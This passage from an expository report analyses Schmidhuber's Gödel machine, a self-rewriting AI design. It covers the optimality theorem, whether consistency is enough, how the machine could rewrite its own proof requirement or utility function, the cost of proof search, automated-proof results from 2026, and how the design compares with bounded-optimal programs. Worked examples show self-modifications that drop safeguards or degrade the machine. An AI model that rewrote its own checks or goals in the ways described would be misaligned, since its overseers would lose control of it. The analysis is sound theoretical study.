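Finding one good rewrite might seem a poor reason to make it, because a better one could turn up an hour later. The Global Optimality Theorem is Schmidhuber's reply. It applies to any utility function that the machine can express formally, and it assumes that the formal system A is consistent. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, then

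utility of starting this switchprog now > utility of waiting for the searcher to produce another one later

In the proof, the machine can either run the candidate code at t1 or continue as before. If it continues, the searcher keeps working and may later find and run any of the other candidates, of which there may be infinitely many. The utility of continuing therefore includes any gain from them. A target theorem states that switching is better than continuing, so it also implies that switching is better than waiting for the alternatives. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved it.

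For example, suppose the searcher has found patch A, worth 10 units, and will soon find patch B, worth 30. A rewrite that installs A and deletes the searcher brings 10 units, while continuing to search brings 30, so the target theorem for this rewrite is false. A rewrite that installs A and keeps the searcher brings some of A's benefit and then all of B's. If the total is 34, its target theorem is true.

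A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now is better than continuing to search, so it may pass over the first improvement it finds. This makes the proofs harder, because a proof in favor of patch A must also cover what the searcher would otherwise have found. A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in the sense that it is better than waiting, whereas a bounded-optimal program has to do at least as well as every program its machine can run.

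Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and by the matching optimality theorem, switching is at least as good as waiting. This can make proofs easier. For example, it may be simple to show that a faster subroutine does no harm, but much harder to show that the machine will put the saved time to good use. The relaxed version also permits pointless rewrites, but only those that do not lower u.

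### Later rewrites and the utility function

The instruction check() protects the machine only as long as the machine's software keeps using it. The first rewrite can replace everything, so the new software might have a less strict test for later rewrites, or no test at all. Readers often asked Schmidhuber what would stop those later rewrites from being destructive.

A Gödel machine's utility function counts all reward until the end of the machine's life, so the value of a rewrite includes the effects of every later rewrite that follows from it. Suppose that the machine would earn 100 units over the rest of its life if it did nothing. A candidate rewrite doubles its rate of earning but drops the proof requirement, and after a tenth of the remaining time the new software overwrites itself with junk and earns nothing more. The total is 2 × 10 = 20 units, which is less than 100, so the target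 theorem is false for this rewrite.

Schmidhuber says that all "meta-levels" collapse into one in a Gödel machine, because the machine applies the same inequality to changes to the solver, the searcher, and the way the searcher changes itself. A designer might otherwise build a program that learns, a second that improves how the first learns, a third that improves the second, and so on. It is less clear whether the machine can prove a target theorem, which states that the inequality holds for a given change. The proof may have to show that future software will be right to act on its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) ran into this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*.

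The utility function is part of the software, so a rewrite can change it. Both sides of the target theorem, however, use the machine's current function. Suppose a mail-sorting machine gets one unit for each letter it sorts and would sort 400 more letters without a rewrite. If it switched to a function that gives a million units for idleness, it would sort none. The current function scores that future 0 and the future without the switch 400, so the target theorem is false. The machine could still adopt a new utility function if doing so led to better results by the current one, for instance because the new function took less time to compute and produced the same actions.

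### Is consistency enough?

The last step in the proof of the Global Optimality Theorem relies on the consistency of the machine's axioms to rule out a proof of a false target theorem. In general, a consistent system can still prove false statements, so ruling them out requires soundness.

Consistency is enough to rule out proofs of false claims when a finite computation could settle those claims. Suppose that the machine has 1,000 steps left, its axioms describe a wholly predictable environment, and all rewards are whole numbers. Simulating both futures then gives the utility of switching and of continuing, and a reasonably strong formal system can turn each step of the simulation into a step of a proof. If the totals are 40 for switching and 50 for continuing, the system can prove that switching is worse. It could also prove the target theorem, which states that switching is better, only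 if it were inconsistent. The same reasoning covers claims that something will never happen, provided that a finite computation could confirm any counterexample.

It fails for claims that something will happen eventually, with no limit on when. The enlarged system from the start of this report, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", yields a counterexample to Schmidhuber's theorem. Suppose a machine that runs forever uses this system for its arithmetic. Its environment gives it a reward of 1,000 units for finding a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but only if it starts searching at t1 and does nothing else from then on. Otherwise it receives 10 units. The system proves that the search will eventually succeed, and therefore that switching to it brings 1,000 units instead of 10. The machine rewrites itself to search, searches forever and receives nothing,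 even though its utility function is formal and its axioms are consistent (if Peano arithmetic is).

The example is contrived, and it fails if the machine has a deadline. If the machine stopped after 10^12 steps, the system would have to prove that a contradiction appears by then, and a finite computation would refute that. Assuming soundness instead of consistency also repairs the theorem for machines that run forever.

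It is hard to ensure that axioms about the physical world are sound. Suppose a hardware axiom states that every memory read takes one step, when it really takes three. A subroutine does 80 calculations, at one step each, and 20 reads. A proposed replacement instead looks everything up in a table, using 50 reads. According to the axioms, the running time falls from 100 steps to 50, but it actually rises from 140 to 150. The machine therefore makes itself slower, even though its axioms are consistent and its proof is valid.

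In this design, observation can make such mistakes worse. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain bit is 1 at a certain step, but state2theorem reads it as 0 because a memory chip has failed. The machine can then prove both that the bit is 1 and that it is 0. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for whatever code is in switchprog. Schmidhuber recognised that real hardware makes errors and suggested axioms that assign probabilities to what the hardware does. If the machine has proved only that an event has a probability of 0.998, observing that the event did not happen creates no contradiction. No theorem is quite certain on hardware that makes errors, and the machine's proof verifier has to allow for this.

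The proof requirement also forces the machine to ignore every improvement whose value does not follow from its axioms, however much time it has. Schmidhuber contends that humans could not do much in such cases either, although human programmers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but not proved beneficial.

### Attempts to build one

In 2011, Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, knew of no full implementation of a Gödel machine. Their short paper that year, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, sets out a revised design. The original description had proved awkward to turn into code. A utility function that adds up rewards over future time steps is tricky to program, the target theorem does not show how the switch bit is connected to switchprog, and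 it is not obvious how the machine's memory should represent the environment and the rewards.

Their solution was to replace future time with a list of the instructions still to be carried out, which programmers call a *continuation*. If the list contains "if B, then C, otherwise D", the machine leaves C and D unexpanded until it has the result of B. Where each instruction has only one possible outcome, the utility of running a continuation c from a state s is

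u(s, c) = expected reward in s + u(s′, c′)

where s′ and c′ are the state and the continuation after the next instruction. The calculation stops when no instructions are left. The target theorem no longer needs a switch bit:

u(s, wait until t and then run switchprog) > u(s, carry on with the scheduler)

The scheduler divides time between the solver and the searcher. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber stressed that the utility function u must come from the state that does the evaluating, never from the future state under evaluation. Otherwise the machine could approve any change to u. The model of the environment, however, comes from the future state, since the machine may have learned something by then.

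The revised theorem allows more than one kind of search, hence the "family" in the title. The searcher can derive theorems from the axioms until it finds one of the right form. Or it can start from a candidate rewrite and a switching time, copy the machine's state into a protected area, and run both continuations there until it has determined whether the inequality holds or the switching time has passed.

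*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, a longer chapter by the same two researchers, appeared in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), edited by Wang and Goertzel. The chapter has sections on nested interpreters, each written in the language it interprets, and on a working "self-reflective" system, whose programs can inspect and change themselves as they run.

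By October 2013, Steunebrink had such a system, called Sleight, which he described in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight consisted of a compiler for the programming language Scheme and a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Code running on the virtual machine could read and change its own source, its variables and the record of which routines had called which, and it could do the same to other processes. The code could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine. Sleight split its work into very small blocks and allowed an interruption between any two, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer had about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself.

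A program running on Sleight could rewrite itself but could not yet prove that it should. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that the Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". The current task was to write the rules for what each Sleight instruction does into a program running on Sleight, where they would play much the same role as the hardware axioms in the original design. The rules were extremely simple, but Steunebrink thought Löb's theorem might still cause trouble.

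Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argued in 2011 that adding a proof searcher to an existing problem solver is always harmless, because if the searcher takes half the processing time, the owner can compensate with a computer twice as fast. This works only if the owner can get the faster computer. On the original computer, a mail sorter whose best rule takes 5 seconds would need 10, and would miss a 6-second deadline. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also warned that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would turn itself into a poor program.

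Steunebrink also did not yet know how well existing automated theorem provers would work in a Gödel machine. Their use usually rests on the assumption that what they reason about does not change, but in a Gödel machine the prover must reason about a running program that contains it and has limited time and memory.

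## What does the search for proofs cost?

In the worst case, a Gödel machine's first search takes about four times the running time of the proof technique that succeeds, divided by the probability that the designer initially assigned to that technique. This probability falls exponentially with the technique's length, so a technique of five instructions may be found within hours, while one of twenty may take far longer than the machine will last. The search also uses steps that the problem solver could have used to earn reward, so a proof can arrive too late to make up for the reward lost while searching for it.

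### Constant factors

Computer scientists usually describe the amount of computation a method needs by how fast it grows as problems get harder. They write f(k) = O(g(k)) if there is a constant c such that f(k) ≤ c × g(k) for every large enough k. For example, 3k² + 50k is O(k²), because it is at most 4k² whenever k is 50 or more.

The notation leaves out the size of c, which can be enormous. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoided the notation as far as possible because even 10^42 is O(1). Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, observed that the runner who finishes last in an Olympic 100-metre final may be only a constant factor slower than the winner. The same paper quotes the computer scientist Leonid Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Constants matter for a Gödel machine because it has a limited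 life and its usual utility function takes account of every step.

### The initial searcher

The crudest way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so every extra bit doubles the work. Schmidhuber's machine instead searches through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. A loop of a few instructions can produce ten thousand similar lines.

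Schmidhuber calls the initial searcher Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS. The "bias" is a probability P(w) that the designer assigns to each technique w before the machine starts. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long, a simple choice is

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

No complete technique is the beginning of another, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, the searcher takes each technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i) and runs it for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, stopping sooner if the technique halts or makes an error. It then undoes whatever the technique wrote in the scratch area.

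Suppose there are three techniques, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In phase 3 they get 4, 2 and 1 steps. In phase 4 they start again and get 8, 4 and 2. Each phase doubles every technique's allowance, so any technique that can finish will eventually get enough time.

A technique that needs f steps succeeds in the first phase for which 2^i × P(w) is at least f. In that phase 2^i is less than 2f/P(w), since otherwise the phase before would have been long enough. The whole phase costs at most 2^i steps, because the probabilities add up to no more than 1, and all the phases up to and including it cost less than 2^(i+1). Therefore

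total search time < 2^(i+1) < 4f / P(w)

This leaves out the time for undoing changes, which Schmidhuber says is not much more than the time for making them.

Schmidhuber proved that if some technique finds proofs of difficulty k in f(k) steps, BIOPS finds them in O(f(k)) steps, because the factor 1/P(w) does not depend on k. The theorem assumes that the technique works no matter when the searcher starts it. This assumption can fail, because a technique can read the machine's latest inputs, so it may produce a proof in one phase and nothing in the next.

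If there are 64 instructions to choose from and a technique is 20 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 64^20 = 2^120, or about 10^36. The table shows the guaranteed search time for techniques that need a million steps, on a machine that gives the searcher 10^12 steps a second.

| Length of technique | 1/P(w) | Search time at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 2^30, about 10^9 | 72 minutes |
| 10 instructions | 2^60, about 10^18 | 146,000 years |
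| 20 instructions | 2^120, about 10^36 | 10^23 years, roughly |

The search may end sooner, because many techniques crash before using up their allowance and more than one technique may work. But twenty instructions are few for a program that has to write the candidate code, pick out the relevant axioms, combine them in the right order and call check().

A better bias greatly shortens the search, but it shifts work from the machine to the designer. If the designer arranges the probabilities so that each of the 20 instructions has a chance of 1/4 at its place in the technique, instead of 1/64, then 1/P(w) falls to 4^20, about 10^12, and the last row of the table becomes 51 days. The designer can also take over some of the proving by adding generally useful theorems to the axioms, so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of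 which theorems to add.

### Costs of related methods

BIOPS adapts a method that Levin published in 1973. Hutter and Schmidhuber developed several other methods from the same idea. In the table, p is the program that solves the problem, l(p) is its length in bits, and t_p(x) is a proven upper limit on its running time for the input x.

| Method | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal search (Levin) | Finding answers that are quick to check | 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer) |
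| HSEARCH (Hutter) | Computing any formally specified function | 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p |
| AIXI(t,l) (Hutter) | Acting in an unknown environment | O(L × 2^L) for set-up, then O(t × 2^l) for each action |
| Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (Schmidhuber) | Solving a series of problems | About 8 × (time to run and test p) / P(p) |
| BIOPS (Schmidhuber) | Finding proofs about the machine | About 4 × f / P(w) |

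Universal search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time, where l(p) is the program's length in bits. For example, to factor a large number, it multiplies the numbers each program outputs and stops when a product equals the original number. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10^1000. A program of only 415 bytes is already slowed by about 10^1000.

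This method suits problems with answers that a program can check quickly, but not the choice of a policy for a whole lifetime, because a machine that tested one policy to the end would have no time left to test another. A Gödel machine replaces the test with a proof of its result, and checking the proof takes much less time.

HSEARCH also uses proofs, and it replaces most of the multiplicative slowdown with an additive one. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs, looking for any that show that some program p computes the required function within a time limit t_p. Another 10% goes on working out what those limits are for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Hutter wrote out the two constants:

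d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40 × 2^(L + 1) × O(L²)

Here l(t_p) is the length of the program that computes the time limit, and L is the length in bits of the proof about p. If L is 1,000, the part of c_p before the O() exceeds 10^302.

Hutter's own example was the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 2002 Hutter could cite one that takes a constant times n^2.81. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a method whose exponent is as close to 2.25 as one likes, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. If HSEARCH's axioms are strong enough for the proof, then HSEARCH has had the same order of running time since 2002, even though nobody knew the method. Nobody could have used HSEARCH to get that speed, because it would first have had to spend the time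 c_p searching for the proof.

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts its environment with a weighted mixture of all computable ones and generally needs unlimited computation. AIXI(t,l) is a limited version. Before it acts, it examines every proof of up to L bits and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. Each program may be at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. At every turn, AIXI(t,l) runs all the programs it kept and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. If L is 100, l is 50 and t is 1,000, the formulas give about 10^32 steps for set-up and 10^18 for each action, ignoring constant factors. At 10^12 steps a second, set-up would take about four trillion years and each action about 13 days.

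The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) shortens later searches by reusing earlier solutions. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on new programs. In Schmidhuber's experiments, OOPS first learned to write strings of k 1s followed by k 2s, for k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs that takes over a billion moves with 30 disks. To find it, OOPS reused code from the first task, which changed the search probabilities and made the search a thousand times as fast.

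BIOPS can use OOPS to shorten later proof searches, but not the first, provided that the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place. Suppose a technique of 20 instructions produced the first target theorem, and the next theorem needs the same 20 followed by three more. Only the last three are new, so the search takes the new technique's running time multiplied by a small constant and by 64³, about 262,000. If the search started from scratch, 64^23, about 10^41, would replace 64³.

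### Can the machine remove its own slowdown?

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could reduce these huge constants, because its proof searcher is ordinary code that it may rewrite. Universal search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) each have a fixed search procedure. A Gödel machine might change the probabilities of its proof techniques, shift time between the searcher and the solver, or add useful theorems to its axioms. If it proved that half of its 64 instructions were useless for the proofs it needs, and dropped them, the factor for a 20-instruction technique would fall from 64^20 to 32^20, so finding later proofs with techniques of that length would be about a million times faster.

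The machine still has to find the proof that justifies this change using its original searcher, which runs no faster than before. Schmidhuber accepts this, writing that the limits of O()-optimality need not matter once the machine has made a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its lifetime. The argument therefore depends on how large that fraction is.

Suppose a machine without a searcher would earn g units of reward per step over a life of T steps. A Gödel machine gives a share σ of its steps to the searcher, so at first it earns only (1 − σ)g per step. At step τ it makes its first rewrite, and from then on it earns g′ per step on average. Ignoring the time for installation, the search pays for itself if

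(1 − σ) × g × τ + g′ × (T − τ) > g × T

For g′ greater than g, this is the same as

τ / T < (g′ − g) / (g′ − (1 − σ)g)

If the searcher gets half the steps and the rewrite doubles g, the right-hand side is 1/(2 − 0.5) = 2/3, so the proof must be found in the first two-thirds of the machine's lifetime. If the rewrite adds only 10% to g, the proof must be found in the first sixth. An improvement of any size is useless if τ exceeds T.

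The bound for BIOPS turns this into a limit on the technique's length. The searcher gets only a share σ of the steps, so τ is at most 4f/(σ × P(w)). For example, a machine might run for 10^18 steps, which is about 32 years at a billion steps a second, and a technique that doubles g might need a million steps. With σ at one half, the bound guarantees that the machine gains enough to make up for the steps spent searching only if the technique has six instructions or fewer. For a machine a thousand times as fast, running for the same 32 years, the limit is seven instructions.

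The designer can reduce the loss from a failed search by giving the searcher less time, which seems better in this example. With σ at 1%, the limit on the original machine drops from six instructions to five, but a machine that never finds a proof loses 1% of its reward instead of half.

The target theorem leaves out time already spent, so it does not show whether the search was worthwhile. Suppose the rewrite that doubles g arrives at 90% of the machine's life. The machine is right to make it, but in total it earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.65 of what it would have earned with no searcher. It could have lost less by proving early that it should stop searching. That proof is also hard to find, because it has to cover everything the searcher might have discovered later.

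### Improvements with no proof

More time helps only if a proof exists, and some improvements have no proof. The Busy Beaver numbers provide an example of this kind of limit. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with n internal states can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot determine the value of BB(230). Aaronson and Adam Yedidia had shown the same for 8,000 states in 2016, and a rapid series of AI-assisted results lowered the number of states in October 2026.

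If ZFC is sound, some Turing machine with 230 states runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Suppose a Gödel machine that uses ZFC for its mathematics and has an unlimited lifetime gives up 1 unit for a guard that will prevent a loss of 1,000 units if that Turing machine ever halts. Removing the guard would save 1 unit and do no harm. But a proof that removal is worthwhile would also prove that the Turing machine never halts, so no such proof exists and the Gödel machine keeps the guard.

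A limited lifetime removes this obstacle, as it did for the machine that searched for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The machine then has to prove only that the Turing machine won't halt within, say, 10^12 steps, which it can do by simulating them. This proof exists but may take more computation than the guard does. Likewise, simulating both sides of a target theorem may take longer than the machine has left to run. In practice, a machine with a deadline is usually limited by how much computation its proofs require.

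Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular rewrite, which is what a Gödel machine needs. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide which is the case for every program. Similarly, no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output, but it takes one line to prove that a program that returns x + x agrees with one that returns 2x. Schmidhuber adds that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine that will meet a limited number of events.

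Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another computes it much faster on all but finitely many inputs, which gives an endless sequence of faster programs. Hutter notes that the programs in this sequence get longer and that no algorithm can generate the sequence. HSEARCH avoids the difficulty by considering only programs with a proof of correctness, and a Gödel machine likewise ignores any speed-up that it cannot prove useful. On a machine with fixed memory, the sequence must end because only finitely many programs fit. The exceptions to each speed-up may also include every input that the machine will ever receive.

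### Automated proof in late 2026

People often asked Schmidhuber whether automated theorem proving is too hard, given that the AI systems of the time needed human help at crucial points. In 2006 he conceded that some proofs are hard to find, but replied that humans face the same fundamental limits. AI systems now solve major open problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 of them, some with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Fortnow noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November the AI company Anthropic released proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

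In October AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than n. A Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on its own, with 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon when he wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that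 Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December.

For a Gödel machine, the new provers amount to a much better search bias. A blind search already fails at 20 instructions, whereas a trained model concentrates on steps that are likely to help, which makes P(w) far larger in the bound for BIOPS. A designer could let such a model propose proof techniques without having to trust it, since only the six special instructions can add a line to a proof. The worst-case guarantee stays the same for any proof the model doesn't favour.

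The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes much less. A program can translate the question "Does this statement have a proof of at most L bits?" into 3-SAT, but a direct translation needs variables for the steps of checking the proof, and Hutter estimates that checking takes on the order of L² steps. With L = 1,000, that could mean a million variables. Even an algorithm that lowered the exponent somewhat below a million would be far slower than trying every proof, which takes about 2^1,000 steps. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems whose translations into 3-SAT add too many variables. In any case, Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough for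 the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search.

A proof that P = NP could matter more. P is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time, which means in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Finding a proof of at most L symbols is in NP. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if the two classes were equal, a program could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. "Efficiently" again describes only how the running time grows, and large constant factors could still make the search impractical. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method finds every short proof, but a machine may still find the ones it needs, as the recent results in mathematics suggest.

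A target theorem also differs in kind from a mathematical conjecture. For the rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine, proving that the new code gives the same results in half the steps involves only two fixed pieces of code, and the new provers should be good at it. It is harder to prove that the machine will therefore earn more reward, because that depends on the environment and on what the existing searcher would find later. BIOPS is a few lines long and fairly easy to reason about, but if the searcher contains a neural network with billions of parameters, the proof may have to bound what that network would have discovered.

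A conjecture stays the same while a prover works on it, and the prover can run on as many computers as its owner will pay for. A Gödel machine's target theorem, however, is useless after its switching time, t1. The machine can choose among many candidate rewrites and needs a proof for only one of them, so it could tolerate a prover that fails nine times out of ten, but the failed attempts use up part of its lifetime.

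## Is a Gödel machine better or worse than a bounded-optimal program chosen by its designer?

A Gödel machine can never score higher than the bounded-optimal program for the same computer and task, because it is itself one of the programs the computer can run. But it can score higher than the program a designer installs, since designers can rarely find the bounded-optimal program and may be wrong about the task. Whether it does depends mainly on how soon it finds a useful proof and whether its axioms allow for the facts the designer got wrong.

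### Two kinds of optimality

The Global Optimality Theorem compares a rewrite only with continuing the present search, whereas bounded optimality would compare it with every program that M can run. Schmidhuber includes this condition when he describes the chosen rewrite as the best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the theorem to another design for self-improving programs, where a rewrite also only has to be better than continuing the search.

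A Gödel machine can accept a rewrite that is far below the best. Suppose it earns 10 units of reward a day, and the best program for its hardware would earn 100. Its searcher finds a patch that raises the daily reward to 11 but deletes the searcher. If the searcher would have found nothing else in the machine's lifetime, the target theorem for this patch is true. If the machine proves the theorem, it will install the patch and earn 11 units a day from then on. The rewrite is globally optimal in the theorem's sense, though it earns about a ninth of what the hardware allows.

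A poor searcher makes this outcome more likely because a rewrite doesn't have to achieve as much to be adopted. If the searcher were about to find the 100-unit program, the target theorem for the small patch would be false.

| | Bounded-optimal program | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the term describes | A goal | A procedure |
| What the standard compares | One program with all others on M | One rewrite with continuing the present search |
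| Who looks for improvements | The designer, before the start | The machine, while it runs |
| Does the score include the cost of looking? | No | Yes |
| What the designer has to supply | The best program | Axioms, a utility function, a first solver and a first searcher |

### Upper and lower limits

Let g be the software that a Gödel machine contains at step 1. It is one of the programs in L_M, so

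V(g, M, E) ≤ V(l_opt, M, E)

Later rewrites cannot exceed this limit, because V(g, M, E) already includes their effects. The two sides are equal if g is bounded-optimal.

Building new hardware does not let a Gödel machine on M outscore l_opt either. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend 10 of those years building faster computers. But other programs on M could build them too. The new computers count as part of the environment, so the score of l_opt includes anything it would gain from them.

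The limit depends on using the same set of programs for the Gödel machine and the designer. In practice, designers search a smaller set. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) defines a bounded-optimal program as the best in a given class, and Russell and Subramanian's worked results cover only programs that run ready-made rules in sequence. With the three rules from the zip-code example and a deadline of 7 seconds, the best such program scores 0.7. A Gödel machine that can write new code might produce a rule with a quality of 0.8 that runs in 6 seconds. It would then beat the best program in the class, because the class includes neither the Gödel machine nor any program that uses the new rule.

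There is also a lower limit, provided that the axioms are true and u measures what the designer wants. Every rewrite then has a higher expected value than continuing without it. So the machine does at least as well, on average, as an identical machine whose switch bit is stuck at 0:

V(g without rewrites, M, E) ≤ V(g, M, E) ≤ V(l_opt, M, E)

This lower limit can be well below what the solver would earn if it did not have to share the machine with a searcher.

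### The designer's search

The best program for a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory is one of 2^(2^26) candidates, a number with about twenty million digits. A designer who tested a trillion candidates every second for a trillion years would test only about 3 × 10^31 of them.

The search is quick if the designer considers only a simple kind of program. In the simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks, at least one best sequence runs the networks in increasing order of quality, so only 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion, need considering. Russell and Subramanian found the best one without trying them all, by building it up from the best shorter sequences. The work grows in proportion to n² × L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. For 40 networks with running times of 1 to 40 units, that is 1,600 × 820, or about 1.3 million steps. Russell and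 Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve with a larger set of programs.

In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, Das (2006) accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but argues that the design problem is itself intractable. The burden of being rational has moved from the agent to the designer, "but the burden still exists". In one of his examples, an agent must predict a yes-or-no outcome 100 times, earning a point for each correct answer and learning the outcome after every guess. Exact probabilistic learning would take too much computation, and none of the many workable substitutes is clearly the best across different kinds of data.

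Das nevertheless thinks it more sensible to have the designer do one large optimisation than to have the agent do one at every decision. The case is stronger if the program will run on many machines. A designer can search once for a program that a thousand mail sorters will use, whereas a thousand Gödel machines would each lose time to their own search unless they shared their proofs.

Bounded optimality gives the designer a goal. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explains that he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution, and that bounded optimality provides one. He also argues that no notion of a rational action makes sense for a limited system, because telling an agent to do what it would have calculated doesn't help if it cannot do the calculation. One can ask only which program would do best on average.

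A Gödel machine faces this kind of decision whenever it chooses between searching and acting. An agent that reasons about how long to reason needs time for that too, and then has to reason about that time, and so on. Das observes that most researchers stop after the first level and hope the result is good enough. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by leaving the whole choice to someone outside the agent. Until a Gödel machine proves its first target theorem, it divides its time as its designer told it to, and the Global Optimality Theorem doesn't show that this division was a good one.

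### A designer who gets the deadline wrong

Suppose a sorter will receive 1,000 letters, one every 7 seconds, and must sort each one before the next arrives. It has the same three rules as before, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The bounded-optimal program runs rule 3 on every letter and scores 700. A designer who wrongly believes the deadline is 5 seconds installs rule 2, which scores 500.

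Now suppose the designer installs a Gödel machine that begins with rule 1. It spends 2 seconds on each letter and the other 5 on proof search. After n letters it proves that it should switch to rule 3, and does so. Ignoring the time for installation, it scores

0.2 × n + 0.7 × (1,000 − n) = 700 − 0.5n

This is more than 500 if n is below 400, so the machine has to find its proof within 400 × 5 = 2,000 seconds. If it runs a billion steps a second, has 64 instructions to choose from, and needs a proof technique that runs for a million steps, the worst-case bound for Schmidhuber's initial searcher guarantees success in that time only if the technique is at most three instructions long.

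Starting with rule 2 is safer. The solver then finishes each letter after 5 seconds, leaving the searcher 2 seconds before the next letter comes. The search is spread over more letters, but the machine earns more from each one.

| Total search time needed | Score when starting with rule 1 | Score when starting with rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 seconds | 650 | 650 |
| 2,000 seconds | 500 | 500 |
| 4,000 seconds | 300 | 500 |
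| No proof in time | 200 | 500 |

The scores in the first two rows match because both machines lose 0.1 units for each second of search. If the search takes longer than 2,000 seconds, the machine that started with rule 2 still does as well as the mistaken designer's program. So a searcher that uses only idle time does no harm here, as long as it fits in memory.

This assumes that the axioms do not repeat the designer's mistake. If they set the deadline at 5 seconds, the machine can prove that rule 3 will always be late. The best rewrite it can then justify is a switch from rule 1 to rule 2, and it ends up with less than 500 because it repeats the designer's error and also loses time to the search. The axioms have to treat the deadline as unknown, perhaps with a probability for each possible value. They also have to describe the running times and qualities of the rules, or include facts from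 which the machine can derive them.

The machine can then prove that an experiment is worthwhile. Schmidhuber includes experiments among the possible rewrites and notes that a trial may have a positive expected value even if its result favours the old behaviour. Suppose the axioms give a 90% chance that the deadline is 5 seconds and a 10% chance that it is 7, and 900 letters remain. Trying rule 3 instead of rule 2 on one letter loses 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43 units on average. If the next letter doesn't arrive before the rule has finished, the machine can keep using rule 3 and gain 0.2 units on each of the other 899 letters. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 899, or about 18 units. If the axioms give a 7-second deadline no chance, the trial has no expected gain and the machine can't prove that it is worthwhile.

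But a designer who wrote down those probabilities could have done the same calculation and chosen a program that tries rule 3 on the first letter and keeps it if it finishes in time. This program scores the full 700 without a proof searcher. The Gödel machine is useful to a designer who knows enough to write true axioms but has not been able to work out which program is best according to them. Working this out takes a minute in this example, but it could take longer than the designer has for a program of a million lines.

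### Limiting the largest loss

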